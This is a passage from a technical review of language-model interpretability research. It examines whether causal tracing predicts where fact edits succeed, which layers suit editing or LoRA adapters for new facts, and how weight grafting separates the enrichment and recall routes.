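Tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The erasure results are perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is should make it easier to remove.

The link was strongest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, probably because the subject is scrambled. Fact Amplification also raises the probability of the same target answer, but it starts from an intact subject, and there tracing added only about one point. In both tracing and Fact Forcing, noise destroys information that must be replaced, by clean outputs in tracing and by new weights in Fact Forcing. A layer where clean outputs can replace it is plausibly also one where new weights can. An ordinary edit has no missing information to replace. Even for Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

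The result held on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset made of questions, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. The high percentages for layer choice did not hold as widely. For Error Injection with ROME, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation on paraphrased prompts, and tracing added 2.4 points. The layer explained about 1% of the variation in side effects on similar subjects. So layer choice predicts how well an edit works on the original prompt much better than it predicts whether the edit generalizes to paraphrases or affects similar subjects.

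The average trace might still help someone pick one layer for the whole model, which is how Meng and colleagues used it. The regression can't test this because each layer's baseline already accounts for anything the facts have in common, including their average trace. Hase and colleagues showed only that a fact's own trace adds little once the layer is known.

### The best layer depends on the model

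Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared layers chosen in this way with those found by exhaustive search. They used a variant of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and recorded the best layer for each fact and the best single layer for each dataset. Editing the single layer usually worked almost as well as choosing a layer for each fact. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 98.7% of the time with the single layer and 100% with a separate choice per fact. The layers that worked well were much the same across datasets but differed in depth between models.

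Layers chosen by average tracing could fall well short of the best fixed layers. On WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, the tracing layer scored 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma, while the best fixed layers scored 82.6% and 85.4%. In an ablation, tracing still beat choosing layers at random. But in Llama 2, random layers averaged 95.8% on a question-answering dataset, which left little room for any method of choosing to improve the score.

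Datta and colleagues propose using gradients to choose the layer instead. For each layer, they compute the gradient of the weights that would make the old answer more likely and the one that would make the new answer more likely, then take the inner product of the two. They choose the layer where this product, summed over a sample of facts, is largest. This method usually found better layers than tracing did, and it was much faster; tracing sometimes took about as long as trying every layer. A gradient measures the effect of changing weights, so it's not surprising that it is a better guide to editing than a measure of recall.

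In Llama models too, the layers where tracing locates recall are close to the best layers to edit, but not the same. *Moir* (2026), which introduces an editing method, reports that tracing located recall in layers 2–8 of Llama-3.1-8B, with a peak at layer 4. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) found that editing layer 1 of Llama 3 worked best on many measures. It found the same for Llama 2, for which earlier work had recommended layer 5.

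The type of model may matter too. Beniwal, Nandagopan D and Singh (2024), in *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, edited blocks of four layers in BLOOM-560M, a 24-layer decoder, and mBERT, a 12-layer encoder that reads text in both directions. After fine-tuning each model to label English claims as supported or refuted, they used MEND, an editing method in which a second network calculates the weight changes, to try to flip the labels of 1,193 claims. The scores below are the percentages of equivalent claims that received the new label, averaged over all combinations of editing and testing language from a set of six.

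| Model | Initial | Middle | Last | Four random layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BLOOM-560M | 61.2 (layers 1–4) | 70.0 (14–17) | 59.2 (21–24) | 60.7 |
| mBERT | 70.2 (layers 1–4) | 77.9 (5–8) | 78.7 (9–12) | 69.3 |

Beniwal and colleagues concluded that decoders keep facts in the middle layers and encoders in the last ones. Editing the middle layers worked clearly better in BLOOM, but editing the last layers of mBERT scored less than a point higher and sometimes changed more unrelated claims. When they edited and tested mBERT in Hindi, unrelated claims kept their labels 79.6% of the time after last-layer edits and 91.8% after middle-layer edits. The task has only two labels, so random guessing would score 50%, which makes these differences harder to interpret than differences in how often a model names the right city.

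The best layers to edit changed even within BLOOM. After fine-tuning on Hindi claims, Hindi edits scored 92.4% in the initial layers and 85.6% in the middle ones. Beniwal and colleagues inferred that the information was now mainly in the initial layers. But the fine-tuning taught the model to judge claims, and the edits changed those judgements, so the initial layers may have become the best place to influence the label without holding most of the information.

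### Why edits work away from the site of recall

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. An edit above the site of recall can outweigh information already in the residual stream, and an edit below it can change what the later layers receive. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that later layers depend on receiving the right input, so it should matter where new information enters. Meng and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that exchanging layers barely changes a model's behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

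Another possibility is that models store facts redundantly, so almost any layer you edit holds part of the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If redundancy were the explanation, tracing should have predicted editing success better for these facts, but it added only 0.2 points to the prediction for ROME. This is evidence against simple redundancy, but it isn't decisive, because tracing can miss a copy that the model doesn't normally use.

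An edit may also override a stored fact without replacing it. ROME chooses v* for its effect on the final answer and leaves the other layers' weights unchanged. If several layers contributed to "Seattle", most of those contributions could remain, outweighed by the edited layer's strong new contribution toward "Paris".

The side effects of editing fit this account. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a model edited to give Los Angeles as the next Olympic host city, which may then give the same answer to other questions about the Olympics. In their tests on GPT-J, answers to questions about an edited subject's other relations stayed the same only 37.4% of the time after ROME edits and 53.2% after MEMIT edits. ROME's key comes almost entirely from the subject's name, so any question containing the name can trigger the new output.

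These explanations overlap, since adding a strong enough answer is one way to override the old one. A higher probability for the new answer can't distinguish them. Checking whether the old answer is still present inside the edited model, and returns when a researcher removes the layer's new contribution, would be more informative.

### Is a successful edit evidence of location?

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, argue that a successful edit is usually not evidence that a behavior is localized where the edit was made. Their example concerns truthfulness rather than recall, but the reasoning applies to both. They used Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they picked the 16 heads whose outputs a probe best separated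 into true and false answers, and added a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful and informative. The same procedure at 16 random heads often did almost nothing. The difference was statistically significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

It disappeared when they searched for the best possible edit at each location. Instead of calculating the vectors from average activations, they trained them to make true answers more likely than false ones, using a rank-one LoRA update:

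r′ = r + ⟨a, o⟩Wb

The vector o contains the outputs of the layer's heads, and W is the matrix that normally adds them to the residual stream r. Training sets a and b, with b non-zero only for the chosen heads. Edits at random heads were now often as good as edits at the 16 selected heads, and both roughly matched training with no restriction on heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as unrestricted training, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

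A "single-head" edit confines only b to the head. Its strength, ⟨a, o⟩, can depend on every head in the layer. This doesn't justify the original inference, because the same was true of edits at random locations. The earlier contrast probably arose because the editing procedure was weak and suited the probed heads. Any comparison of layers that uses only one training recipe is open to the same problem.

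Wang and Veitch argue that a successful edit shows only that editing that location can change the behaviour. To show that the behaviour is located there, we would need evidence that the location is unique, or at least necessary. They accept that a definition between these two standards could be useful, but see none that would count a location as special if a random one works just as well.

### What defenders of tracing can still claim

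Meng and colleagues provided stronger evidence than a single successful edit, because they compared locations and measured generalization as well as success on the original prompt. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLPs at the last subject token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Tracing may therefore be more useful for choosing the token and module type than for choosing the exact layer.

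Traces of individual facts are also noisy, which would weaken any correlation with editing success even if the two were related. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Averages over many facts should be more reliable, and in some models they do match the results of editing. Park and Jo found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of the diffusion model LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers well above the traced region. Two other methods of locating recall agreed closely with tracing in both models, which suggests that tracing located recall correctly in Dream and that edits there can succeed in more layers.

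Pan and colleagues respond to the criticism by looking for facts in individual MLP neurons. Their method scores each neuron by multiplying its activation at the end of the prompt by how strongly its output weights favour the answer, then edits only the top-scoring neurons. On GPT-J, 99.8% of its edits succeeded and 84.2% of the answers about other relations stayed the same, more than twice ROME's figure, though the generated text became more repetitive. By the end of the prompt, the model has read the relation as well as the subject, which may explain why these edits change fewer answers about other relations. The improvement could also come from changing fewer weights or from a different training objective, so it doesn't show that the facts were in those neurons.

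Tracing can at least narrow the choice of layers. In a multimodal version of Gemma 3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that traced layers beat the last three layers on four of five measures, but by no more than about four points. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to choose layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B for editing and also compared eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 facts. Comparing ranges directly tests where changing the weights works, so it should count for more than the trace when deciding where to place adapters.

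## What changes when new facts are trained into early, middle or late layers only?

In the most direct test so far, adapters in the late layers learned invented facts better than adapters in the early or middle layers, but much worse than adapters in all layers at once. In some other experiments the early layers did better, and in others almost any layer could learn a fact with enough training. The late layers' advantage probably shows where a short round of training can most easily install an answer, but it is weak evidence about where a model has to keep its facts.

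### Teaching a model about Norvessa

Ramnauth and Scassellati invented 25 facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, the device a person invented or the institute a person belongs to. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on several examples of each fact, then tested it with 22 new questions per fact. For the fact that Norvessa's capital is Lumo, the questions were of these kinds:

| Kind of question | Per fact | Example | Right answer |
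|---|---:|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5 | What is the capital of Norvessa? | Lumo |
| Paraphrase | 5 | The same question in other words | Lumo |
| Transfer | 6 | Which city is Norvessa governed from? | Lumo |
| Negative control | 6 | Is Norvessa's capital Merin? | no |

They turned the answers into three scores:

acquisition = ½ × (in-distribution accuracy + paraphrase accuracy)

transfer = accuracy on the transfer questions

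boundedness = accuracy on the negative controls

Before comparing sites, they looked for the smallest number of training examples that worked with adapters in all 32 layers. Six examples per fact gave 51.7% acquisition, eight gave 89.6% and ten gave 90.1%, so they settled on eight. They then trained rank-8 adapters in every layer, or in only eight early, middle or late layers, and repeated each run with three random seeds. These are the average scores in per cent:

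| Adapter site | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full-stack | 89.6 | 82.0 | 33.3 |
| Early | 32.4 | 20.4 | 37.6 |
| Middle | 38.0 | 35.3 | 46.9 |
| Late | 52.1 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

Late adapters beat early ones by 19.7 points on acquisition (95% interval 18.0 to 21.6) and by 42.7 on transfer (35.3 to 47.3). The intervals come from resampling three training runs, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different set of invented facts. Early adapters raised accuracy on the transfer questions by only five points, from 15.3% before training.

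Boundedness is harder to interpret. The untrained model scored 99.3% on the negative controls because it had no facts about Norvessa to misapply. In an initial test with two examples per fact, full-stack adapters had learned about a third of the answers, but boundedness had already fallen to 29.3%, so most of the drop came before most of the learning. The late adapters' score of 57.1% shows that they preserved more of the untrained model's performance on these controls, but not that they learned when the fact applies. They may also have made the model more likely to answer "no" in general. Ramnauth and Scassellati checked for this bias in three of their other tasks but not in this one.

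### Matching the number of trained parameters

Adapters in 32 layers have four times as many parameters as adapters of the same rank in eight layers, which might explain why full-stack training did best. To test this, Ramnauth and Scassellati raised the rank of the eight-layer adapters to 32 in one control and lowered the rank of the full-stack adapters to 2 in another. Each cell below gives acquisition, transfer and boundedness.

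| Adapter site | Rank 32 in 8 layers, rank 8 in all 32 | Rank 8 in 8 layers, rank 2 in all 32 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full-stack | 88.3 / 82.9 / 33.1 | 87.2 / 86.0 / 40.9 |
| Early | 35.3 / 18.9 / 36.9 | 35.2 / 16.4 / 36.4 |
| Middle | 37.6 / 35.3 / 46.4 | 40.4 / 33.6 / 41.8 |
| Late | 50.1 / 62.4 / 56.0 | 50.9 / 65.1 / 57.3 |

Changing the adapters' rank barely changes the pattern. Quadrupling the rank of the late adapters did not help them learn more facts, so the 25 facts had probably not exhausted their capacity. With the same number of parameters, very low-rank adapters in every layer reached 86.0% transfer, while higher-rank adapters in only the late layers reached 65.1%. Being able to make small changes in many layers seems to help more than being able to make larger changes in a few.

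This control has a gap, though. LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, and Ramnauth and Scassellati report neither α nor the learning rate. If they kept α fixed while raising the rank from 8 to 32, the multiplier fell by a factor of four, which could have hidden some of the benefit of the extra parameters.

### Words, rules and procedures

If late adapters were simply easier to train, they should do best at everything. They don't. Ramnauth and Scassellati used the same design for four other kinds of learning:

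- **Word meanings:** "daxel" means bird.
- **Behavioural policies:** when an email request names no recipient, ask for one.
- **Causal rules:** opening Valve A lowers the temperature.
- **Procedures:** a device is ready only after setup, activation and verification.

Each cell again gives acquisition, transfer and boundedness, from the main experiment with rank-8 adapters.

| Task | Full-stack | Early | Middle | Late |
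|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word meanings | 99.7 / 84.9 / 39.7 | 97.2 / 40.6 / 68.0 | 86.4 / 50.7 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 55.0 / 33.7 |
| Behavioural policies | 94.0 / 94.2 / 89.6 | 84.1 / 88.2 / 73.1 | 88.0 / 90.4 / 85.8 | 93.1 / 87.6 / 64.2 |
| Causal rules | 100.0 / 80.2 / 50.0 | 93.5 / 55.1 / 28.4 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 50.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 / 44.7 |
| Procedures | 82.7 / 68.7 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 33.8 / 44.0 | 75.6 / 62.4 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 / 82.0 |

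Early adapters learned word meanings almost as well as adapters on all layers. Middle adapters were the best of the three at transferring causal rules and procedures. For behavioural policies, late adapters were best at learning the action, while middle adapters were much better at withholding it when it wasn't called for.

Some of these differences are less reliable than they appear. The rank-8 adapters in the second capacity control had the same rank and number of layers as those in the main experiment, so their scores should be similar. For facts, the scores differ by about five points at most. But the boundedness of early adapters on procedures was 44.0% in one experiment and 11.1% in the other, and their transfer on word meanings was 40.6% and 64.2%. The late adapters' high boundedness on procedures also comes at least partly from a tendency to answer that a procedure is incomplete.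 They gave that answer wrongly on 21.1% of the paraphrased questions about completed procedures.

The contrast between words and facts still shows that training can make useful changes in the early layers. A plausible reason for the contrast is that the model already has a representation of birds. An early adapter only has to make the vector at "daxel" resemble the one at "bird", and the frozen layers above can then process it as they would "bird". The model has no existing representation like this for Lumo.

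Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give some support to this idea in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 12B on facts about a city or a mathematical function identified only by a codename. For example, the model learned how far "City 12345" was from other cities, then had to identify the city and answer further questions about it. They placed a rank-64 adapter on one MLP matrix in one layer at a time. For the function 3x + 2, adapters in the early to middle layers worked well, with layer 2 the best, and late adapters did poorly. When the city was Tokyo, layer 15 worked best. Adapters in all layers at once failed on both tasks, perhaps because they overfitted the training examples.

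The successful adapters added a vector in nearly the same direction on almost any text. Wang and colleagues got similar results by training just one vector, added at the codename. They suggest that the vector steers the model toward a concept it already has. If so, early and middle layers may be good places to attach a new name to a concept the model already knows, even if short training runs there are bad at teaching a completely new association.

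### Does the result hold in other models?

Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment in four more models. Late adapters beat early ones on fact transfer in all five, by these margins:

| Model | Late minus early, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 63.3 |

Late adapters beat early ones in all five models, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with five models. This test compares only late and early adapters, so it doesn't establish that late adapters also beat middle ones in every model.

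They did not choose a new number of training examples for each model, and this number can matter a great deal. On causal rules, full-stack adapters in Gemma transferred 16.0% of the time with ten examples, the number that had suited Llama, and 57.3% of the time with 24. Gemma's small margin on facts might have a similar cause.

Across five tasks, five models and three seeds, the task accounted for 25.0% of the variation in the three windows' scores relative to full-stack training, and the model accounted for 34.2%. The remaining 40.8% came from differences between seeds and from particular combinations of task and model. Knowing the model is therefore at least as useful as knowing the task for predicting these scores. Qwen reversed the result for word meanings, with late adapters scoring 47.7 points higher than early ones on acquisition.

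### Were the early adapters undertrained?

Ramnauth and Scassellati chose eight examples per fact because that was enough for full-stack adapters. They then used the same number for every site, without checking whether early, middle or late adapters would have kept improving. Their own initial tests are a reason to suspect that the early ones would have:

| Adapters | Examples per fact | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
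|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full-stack | 2 | 32.4 | 20.7 | 29.3 |
| Early | 8 | 32.4 | 20.4 | 37.6 |
| Full-stack | 4 | 58.4 | 48.7 | 30.7 |
| Late | 8 | 52.1 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

Early adapters with eight examples match full-stack adapters with two on learning and transfer, so they may simply learn more slowly. Late adapters acquired somewhat fewer facts than full-stack adapters with four examples but scored much higher on transfer and boundedness, so placing adapters late seems to change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

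*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that how a model is trained matters. Researchers who edit facts by fine-tuning have often trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next without returning. Yang and colleagues instead trained on all the facts in repeated passes, as in ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and an adaptive form of LoRA in Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of facts learned from 3.8% to 90.5%. With another fine-tuning method, the share rose from 75.3% to 99.7%.

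In 160 runs, they then separately trained the whole layer, its attention, its MLP, or one of two MLP matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers. Llama learned nearly all the facts at almost every location, as did Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. But generalization to paraphrased questions was highest around layers 3–8, fell in the middle layers and had a smaller second peak around layers 20–25.

This seems to conflict with the idea that early layers are unsuitable for new facts. However, Yang and colleagues changed the original weights, while Ramnauth and Scassellati trained low-rank adapters, and a full-matrix update can make changes that a rank-8 adapter can't. Yang and colleagues also found that training several layers or the whole model worked badly, the opposite of Ramnauth and Scassellati's result for full-stack adapters. The two groups may have been measuring how well each location suits a particular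 training method.

Only a search over recipes can separate the two, and few studies include one. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) includes a small search, which tests an adapter on one MLP matrix in layer 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 or 24 of a 32-layer model, with three learning rates for each. The best combination beat the original model on all three datasets but did worse than ordinary training of the full network. This agrees with the Norvessa result that restricting the training site reduces learning somewhat, though the search varied only the layer and learning rate and used one dataset and one seed.

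### Untested layers and odd transfer scores

Ramnauth and Scassellati don't say which eight of Llama's layers their windows leave out. If the windows sit at the bottom, exact middle and top of the stack, the missing layers are 9–12 and 21–24, counting from 1. The upper gap would then include layer 22, which Yang and colleagues finally recommended for Llama 3 8B, and most of the region where they found their second peak. If the top quarter has an advantage, it could therefore be because it is at the edge of a region where the layers just below it work better.

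Late adapters scored higher on transfer (63.1%) than on acquisition (52.1%), which is also puzzling. Transfer should be the harder test, since the model must apply the fact in a less familiar form. At every other site, transfer was lower than acquisition.

The mixture of question formats may explain this. Before training, the model got 15.3% of the transfer questions right and none of the direct ones, so some transfer questions must be answerable without knowing the fact. Some may be yes/no questions. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe such questions in their word-meaning task, where the right answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", but they don't give a breakdown of question formats for facts. Recognizing "Lumo" in a question could also be easier than producing the name.

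Yet yes/no questions aren't always easier. In the word-meaning task, full-stack adapters correctly answered 100% of the transfer questions that asked for the concept but only 84.9% of all transfer questions, so the yes/no ones must have been harder. The format could therefore raise or lower a transfer score, and might do so differently at each site. *The Future of Facts* (2026) scores the formats separately. After training a model on sentences about, say, a made-up cure for a made-up disease, it tests whether the model can name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one. Scoring the Norvessa questions this way would show whether late adapters are better at recalling the capital or mainly at recognizing it.

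### Other comparisons by depth

In *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to an independent test, as background to a new memory system. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on 19,086 answers from a question-answering dataset, with adapters in layers 1–8, 9–16 or 17–24 of the model's 24 layers. Each set of adapters had 835,584 trainable parameters and used rank 8, an α of 16 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

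| Layers | Recall of the new answer | Recall from a paraphrase | Unrelated fact kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–8 | 56.9 | 51.6 | 94.4 |
| 9–16 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 92.7 |
| 17–24 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 74.6 |

The late layers again learned best and the early ones worst, but the middle layers came within two points of the late ones on the original question, compared with a gap of 14 points in the Norvessa experiment. Training the late layers also did much more damage this time. More than a quarter of the model's answers about unrelated facts were wrong afterwards, even though Shi and colleagues had trained it to preserve those answers.

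This doesn't contradict the high boundedness of late adapters in the Norvessa experiment, because a model could correctly deny that Norvessa's capital is Merin while forgetting the capital of France. Shi and colleagues' middle window had the highest harmonic mean of the three scores, at 69.3, compared with 67.3 for the late layers and 63.1 for the early ones.

The tests were lenient because the model was given the correct earlier words of an answer before predicting each next word, and was tested on each fact immediately after training on it. The adapters were only on attention matrices, so adapters on the MLPs might give a different result, especially if the MLPs are where a model adds facts about a subject.

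Back and colleagues got their opposite result by comparing adapters in the early and late halves of Llama-3.1-8B, at ranks up to 64 and with 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of new information. On CounterFact, where the new answers contradict facts already stored in the model, early adapters generally did better than late ones, which reached their limit sooner as the number of facts grew. Early adapters sometimes even beat adapters in all layers. MLP adapters beat attention adapters at every setting they tested.

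Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- **The windows.** The first 16 layers include at least four that probably belong to none of Ramnauth and Scassellati's windows, and part of their middle one.
- **The training.** Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps of eight examples each, which may have given early adapters time to catch up.
- **The facts.** The model already has a rich representation of Paris. Early adapters can alter it and let the later layers extract an answer in the usual way. For Norvessa, they have to build one from almost nothing.

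Back and colleagues' other dataset, which consists of invented names and phone numbers, partly tests the last explanation. The advantage of early layers was less consistent there, and the two halves of the model sometimes performed about equally at low ranks, as expected if early layers are mainly good at revising familiar subjects. But some low-rank adapters that covered only part of the model failed to train reliably on this dataset, so the comparison may again reflect the training recipe.

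*Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of knowledge editing, also found that early layers worked best for medical facts. It compares edits to layers 4–8, 11–15, 18–22 and 25–29 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 exam questions and several forms of the new information, from a bare answer to a long explanation. Layers 4–8 gave the best results, with average scores between 0.433 and 0.583. Early layers were also best in a smaller Llama model and in a Qwen model, though edits to the Qwen model's deep layers also scored above 0.4. The study concludes that models store medical knowledge mainly in shallow layers, but the success of the edits doesn't show this, for the reasons Hase and colleagues and Wang and Veitch gave. The results are more useful as a guide to where to edit, though 100 questions are too few to settle small differences.

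### Is a late advantage at odds with recall in earlier layers?

The Norvessa result appears at first to conflict with the evidence that MLPs in the lower half of a model supply facts about a subject. The tracing results in *Moir* placed recall in layers 2–8 of Llama-3.1-8B itself, and those layers probably fall almost entirely inside the window where adapters did worst.

But tracing follows facts that the model learned from its original training text, when all its layers could change together. Early MLPs could learn to add information about a subject while later attention learned to extract it. When an early adapter is trained on Norvessa, the layers above it are frozen and can't adapt to what it adds. A late adapter can instead add a vector at the end of the prompt that directly raises the score of the right token. It needs only enough information from the layers below to distinguish Norvessa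 from the other 24 subjects and identify which attribute the question asks about.

The short route would explain why late adapters learn quickly even if the late layers didn't hold the facts before fine-tuning. A suitable early change may also exist, even though the early adapters failed to learn it. ROME can install a new answer by editing one MLP in the lower half of GPT-2 XL, but it first computes the vector that makes the frozen layers produce that answer, and only then changes the weights. Ordinary training has to find that vector and the weights that produce it at the same time, from a few examples.

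A late adapter on attention might extend the upper-layer heads that Geva and colleagues found linking subjects to their attributes, rather than only attach an answer to a question. The behavioural scores can't distinguish this from a shortcut at the output.

Two later studies give some reason to suspect that a late adapter can teach the model to state a new fact without making it usable in reasoning. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuning wrote new facts near the output, where the model could state them but not use them in a further step of reasoning. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) similarly reports that a newly trained fact is stored in a deeper layer than the middle layer where the model needs it. Ramnauth and Scassellati's transfer questions don't test for this problem. The answer to "Which city is Norvessa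 governed from?" is still "Lumo", so a late adapter can pass by producing that name, even if the rest of the model has no usable representation of Lumo as a city.

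## Where do new facts go when every layer can change?

When fine-tuning can change every layer, a model seems to learn a new fact in two ways. Some weight changes matter while the model reads the subject's name, and others matter at the last token of the prompt, just before it answers. The changes that matter at the last token are mostly in the top layers. It is still unclear which layers matter at the subject's name.

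In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (2025), Nief, Richardson and colleagues found these two routes by running models that combined original and fine-tuned weights. They presented a later version, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026.

### Swapping weights one token at a time

Dynamic weight grafting needs two copies of a model, the original and one that researchers have fine-tuned on new facts. It works as follows:

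1. The researchers choose where to use fine-tuned weights. They can choose token positions, layers, or single matrices within a layer.
2. They run the prompt through the model one token at a time, loading the chosen mixture of weights for each token.
3. After each token, they save its keys and values, which are the vectors that later positions use when they attend to it. Later tokens therefore use whatever the earlier mixture of weights produced.
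4. They check whether the model now gives the new answer.

For a component c, such as one layer's MLP, the weights at token t are

θ_c(t) = θ_c^original if γ_c(t) = 0, or θ_c^fine-tuned if γ_c(t) = 1

The researchers set each switch γ_c(t) by hand. Earlier grafting methods used one mixture for the whole text, so they couldn't separate what a layer does at a name from what it does at the end of the prompt.

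If a few fine-tuned weights bring back the new answer, they are sufficient for it. To test whether they are also necessary, the researchers replace only those weights with the originals and keep the fine-tuned weights everywhere else.

The two sets of weights mostly worked together, even though fine-tuning could have changed the model's internal vectors too much for that. Some mixtures, however, gave high probability to common words such as "the".

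### What activation patching overwrites

Activation patching, the method behind causal tracing, swaps vectors instead of weights. As with causal tracing, copying the residual stream after layer ℓ from the fine-tuned model into the original brings along the contributions of all the lower layers, so layer ℓ might have retrieved the fact or only passed it on. The copy also overwrites whatever the original model had computed at that position.

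In the notation used earlier for the residual stream, with Δ for everything a layer adds, the two interventions are:

patching: h_ℓ = h_ℓ^fine-tuned

grafting: h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_ℓ^fine-tuned(h_(ℓ−1))

A grafted layer applies its fine-tuned weights to the vector already in the stream, so the effects of lower fine-tuned layers are not carried over unless the researchers grafted those layers too. Some tracing experiments instead copy only one module's output from the fine-tuned run. This leaves the rest of the stream intact, but the fine-tuned model computed that output from its own stream, which may already have contained the answer.

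In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of activation patching and use a similar method to study instruction following. They copy the weights of individual attention heads or MLP neurons from an instruction-tuned model into the model it was tuned from, then measure how far an internal vector at a chosen layer shifts toward the state associated with following the instruction. The weights that produced the largest shifts were in early layers, while heads in the middle layers collected and passed on the signal. The measure could not have detected a source above the chosen layer, because weights there can't affect the vector. Still, the results illustrate how a layer can be important when the model runs even if training stored the new behaviour elsewhere.

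A failed graft is also ambiguous, because the grafted weights may be irrelevant to the fact or may need an input that only other fine-tuned weights can supply.

### A thousand invented films

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of four small models: GPT-2 XL (48 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32), Gemma 1.1 2B (18) and Llama 3.2 1B (16). They built three datasets of 1,000 records each, describing films and their casts. The first paired invented films with real actors, and the second paired invented films with invented actors. The third shuffled the pairings of real films and real actors, contradicting facts that a model may have already learned.

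Each record supplied the names and details for five short articles and five shorter texts (two questions with answers and three plain statements), for a total of almost 10,000 examples per dataset. A fifth of the examples were set aside for validation. Training on the rest used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and ran for up to ten passes, so each record could appear about 80 times.

The main test prompt had the form "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", and the right answer was the first token of the co-star's name. The prompt did not include the film's title. The model processes "Keanu Reeves" before the words that ask for a co-star, so any useful change at the name has to add the association in advance.

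Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. They chose this top-5 score partly because a name can begin with different tokens. "Robert", for instance, might start with "R", "Rob" or "Robert".

### Enrichment and recall

In the first experiments, each position used either all of the fine-tuned weights or none. The results below are for invented films with real actors.

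| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | All or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, compared with 100% after full fine-tuning; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except those two positions | Near zero in all four models |
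| Everything except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the first actor's name | Higher than with the last token only, except in Gemma |

Nief and colleagues call the route through the actor's name "enrichment", after the process that Geva and colleagues described for facts from original training. Fine-tuned weights add the new association to the vectors at the name, and the original weights can then extract it at the end of the prompt. Nief and colleagues call the route at the last token "recall". In this route, the original weights, which contain nothing about the new film, process the actor's name, and fine-tuned weights then produce the co-star's name at the last token.

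For some facts the model needed both routes, and for others either was enough. The near-zero result in the fourth row suggests that the model needs at least one of them. But the last two rows show that the words between the name and the last token can matter too. GPT-2 XL can often answer with the original weights at the last token, as long as the fine-tuned weights are used at every token before it. Nief and colleagues suggest that the model can also extract the association at those in-between words and pass it on. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, using the fine-tuned weights at those words as well as the last token helped much more than using them at the last token alone.

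The last token of the main prompt, "with", is also part of the phrase that expresses the relation, so recall might have depended on the word itself rather than on its position. To check, they used a question about who starred alongside the actor, followed by the start of an answer, "An actor named". The results were similar with "named" as the last token.

Nief and colleagues were also surprised to find similar results for invented actors and for shuffled real casts. This is some evidence against the idea that early changes are mainly useful for revising what a model knows about familiar subjects, which is one possible explanation for the disagreement between Back and colleagues and the Norvessa experiment. The evidence is indirect because Nief and colleagues didn't train early and late layers separately.

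### How generous is the top-5 score?

Top-5 accuracy can make a weak trace of a fact look like successful recall. The paper lists the probabilities for five randomly chosen examples from Gemma with only the last token fine-tuned:

| Right answer | Its probability | Most probable token | Counted as correct? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Elizabeth | 4.0% | Julie (49.5%) | Yes |
| Uta | 0.8% | John (90.1%) | Yes |
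| Jennifer | 70.6% | Jennifer (70.6%) | Yes |
| Marcia | 1.7% | John (15.2%) | No |
| Heather | 3.5% | Ly (91.6%) | Yes |

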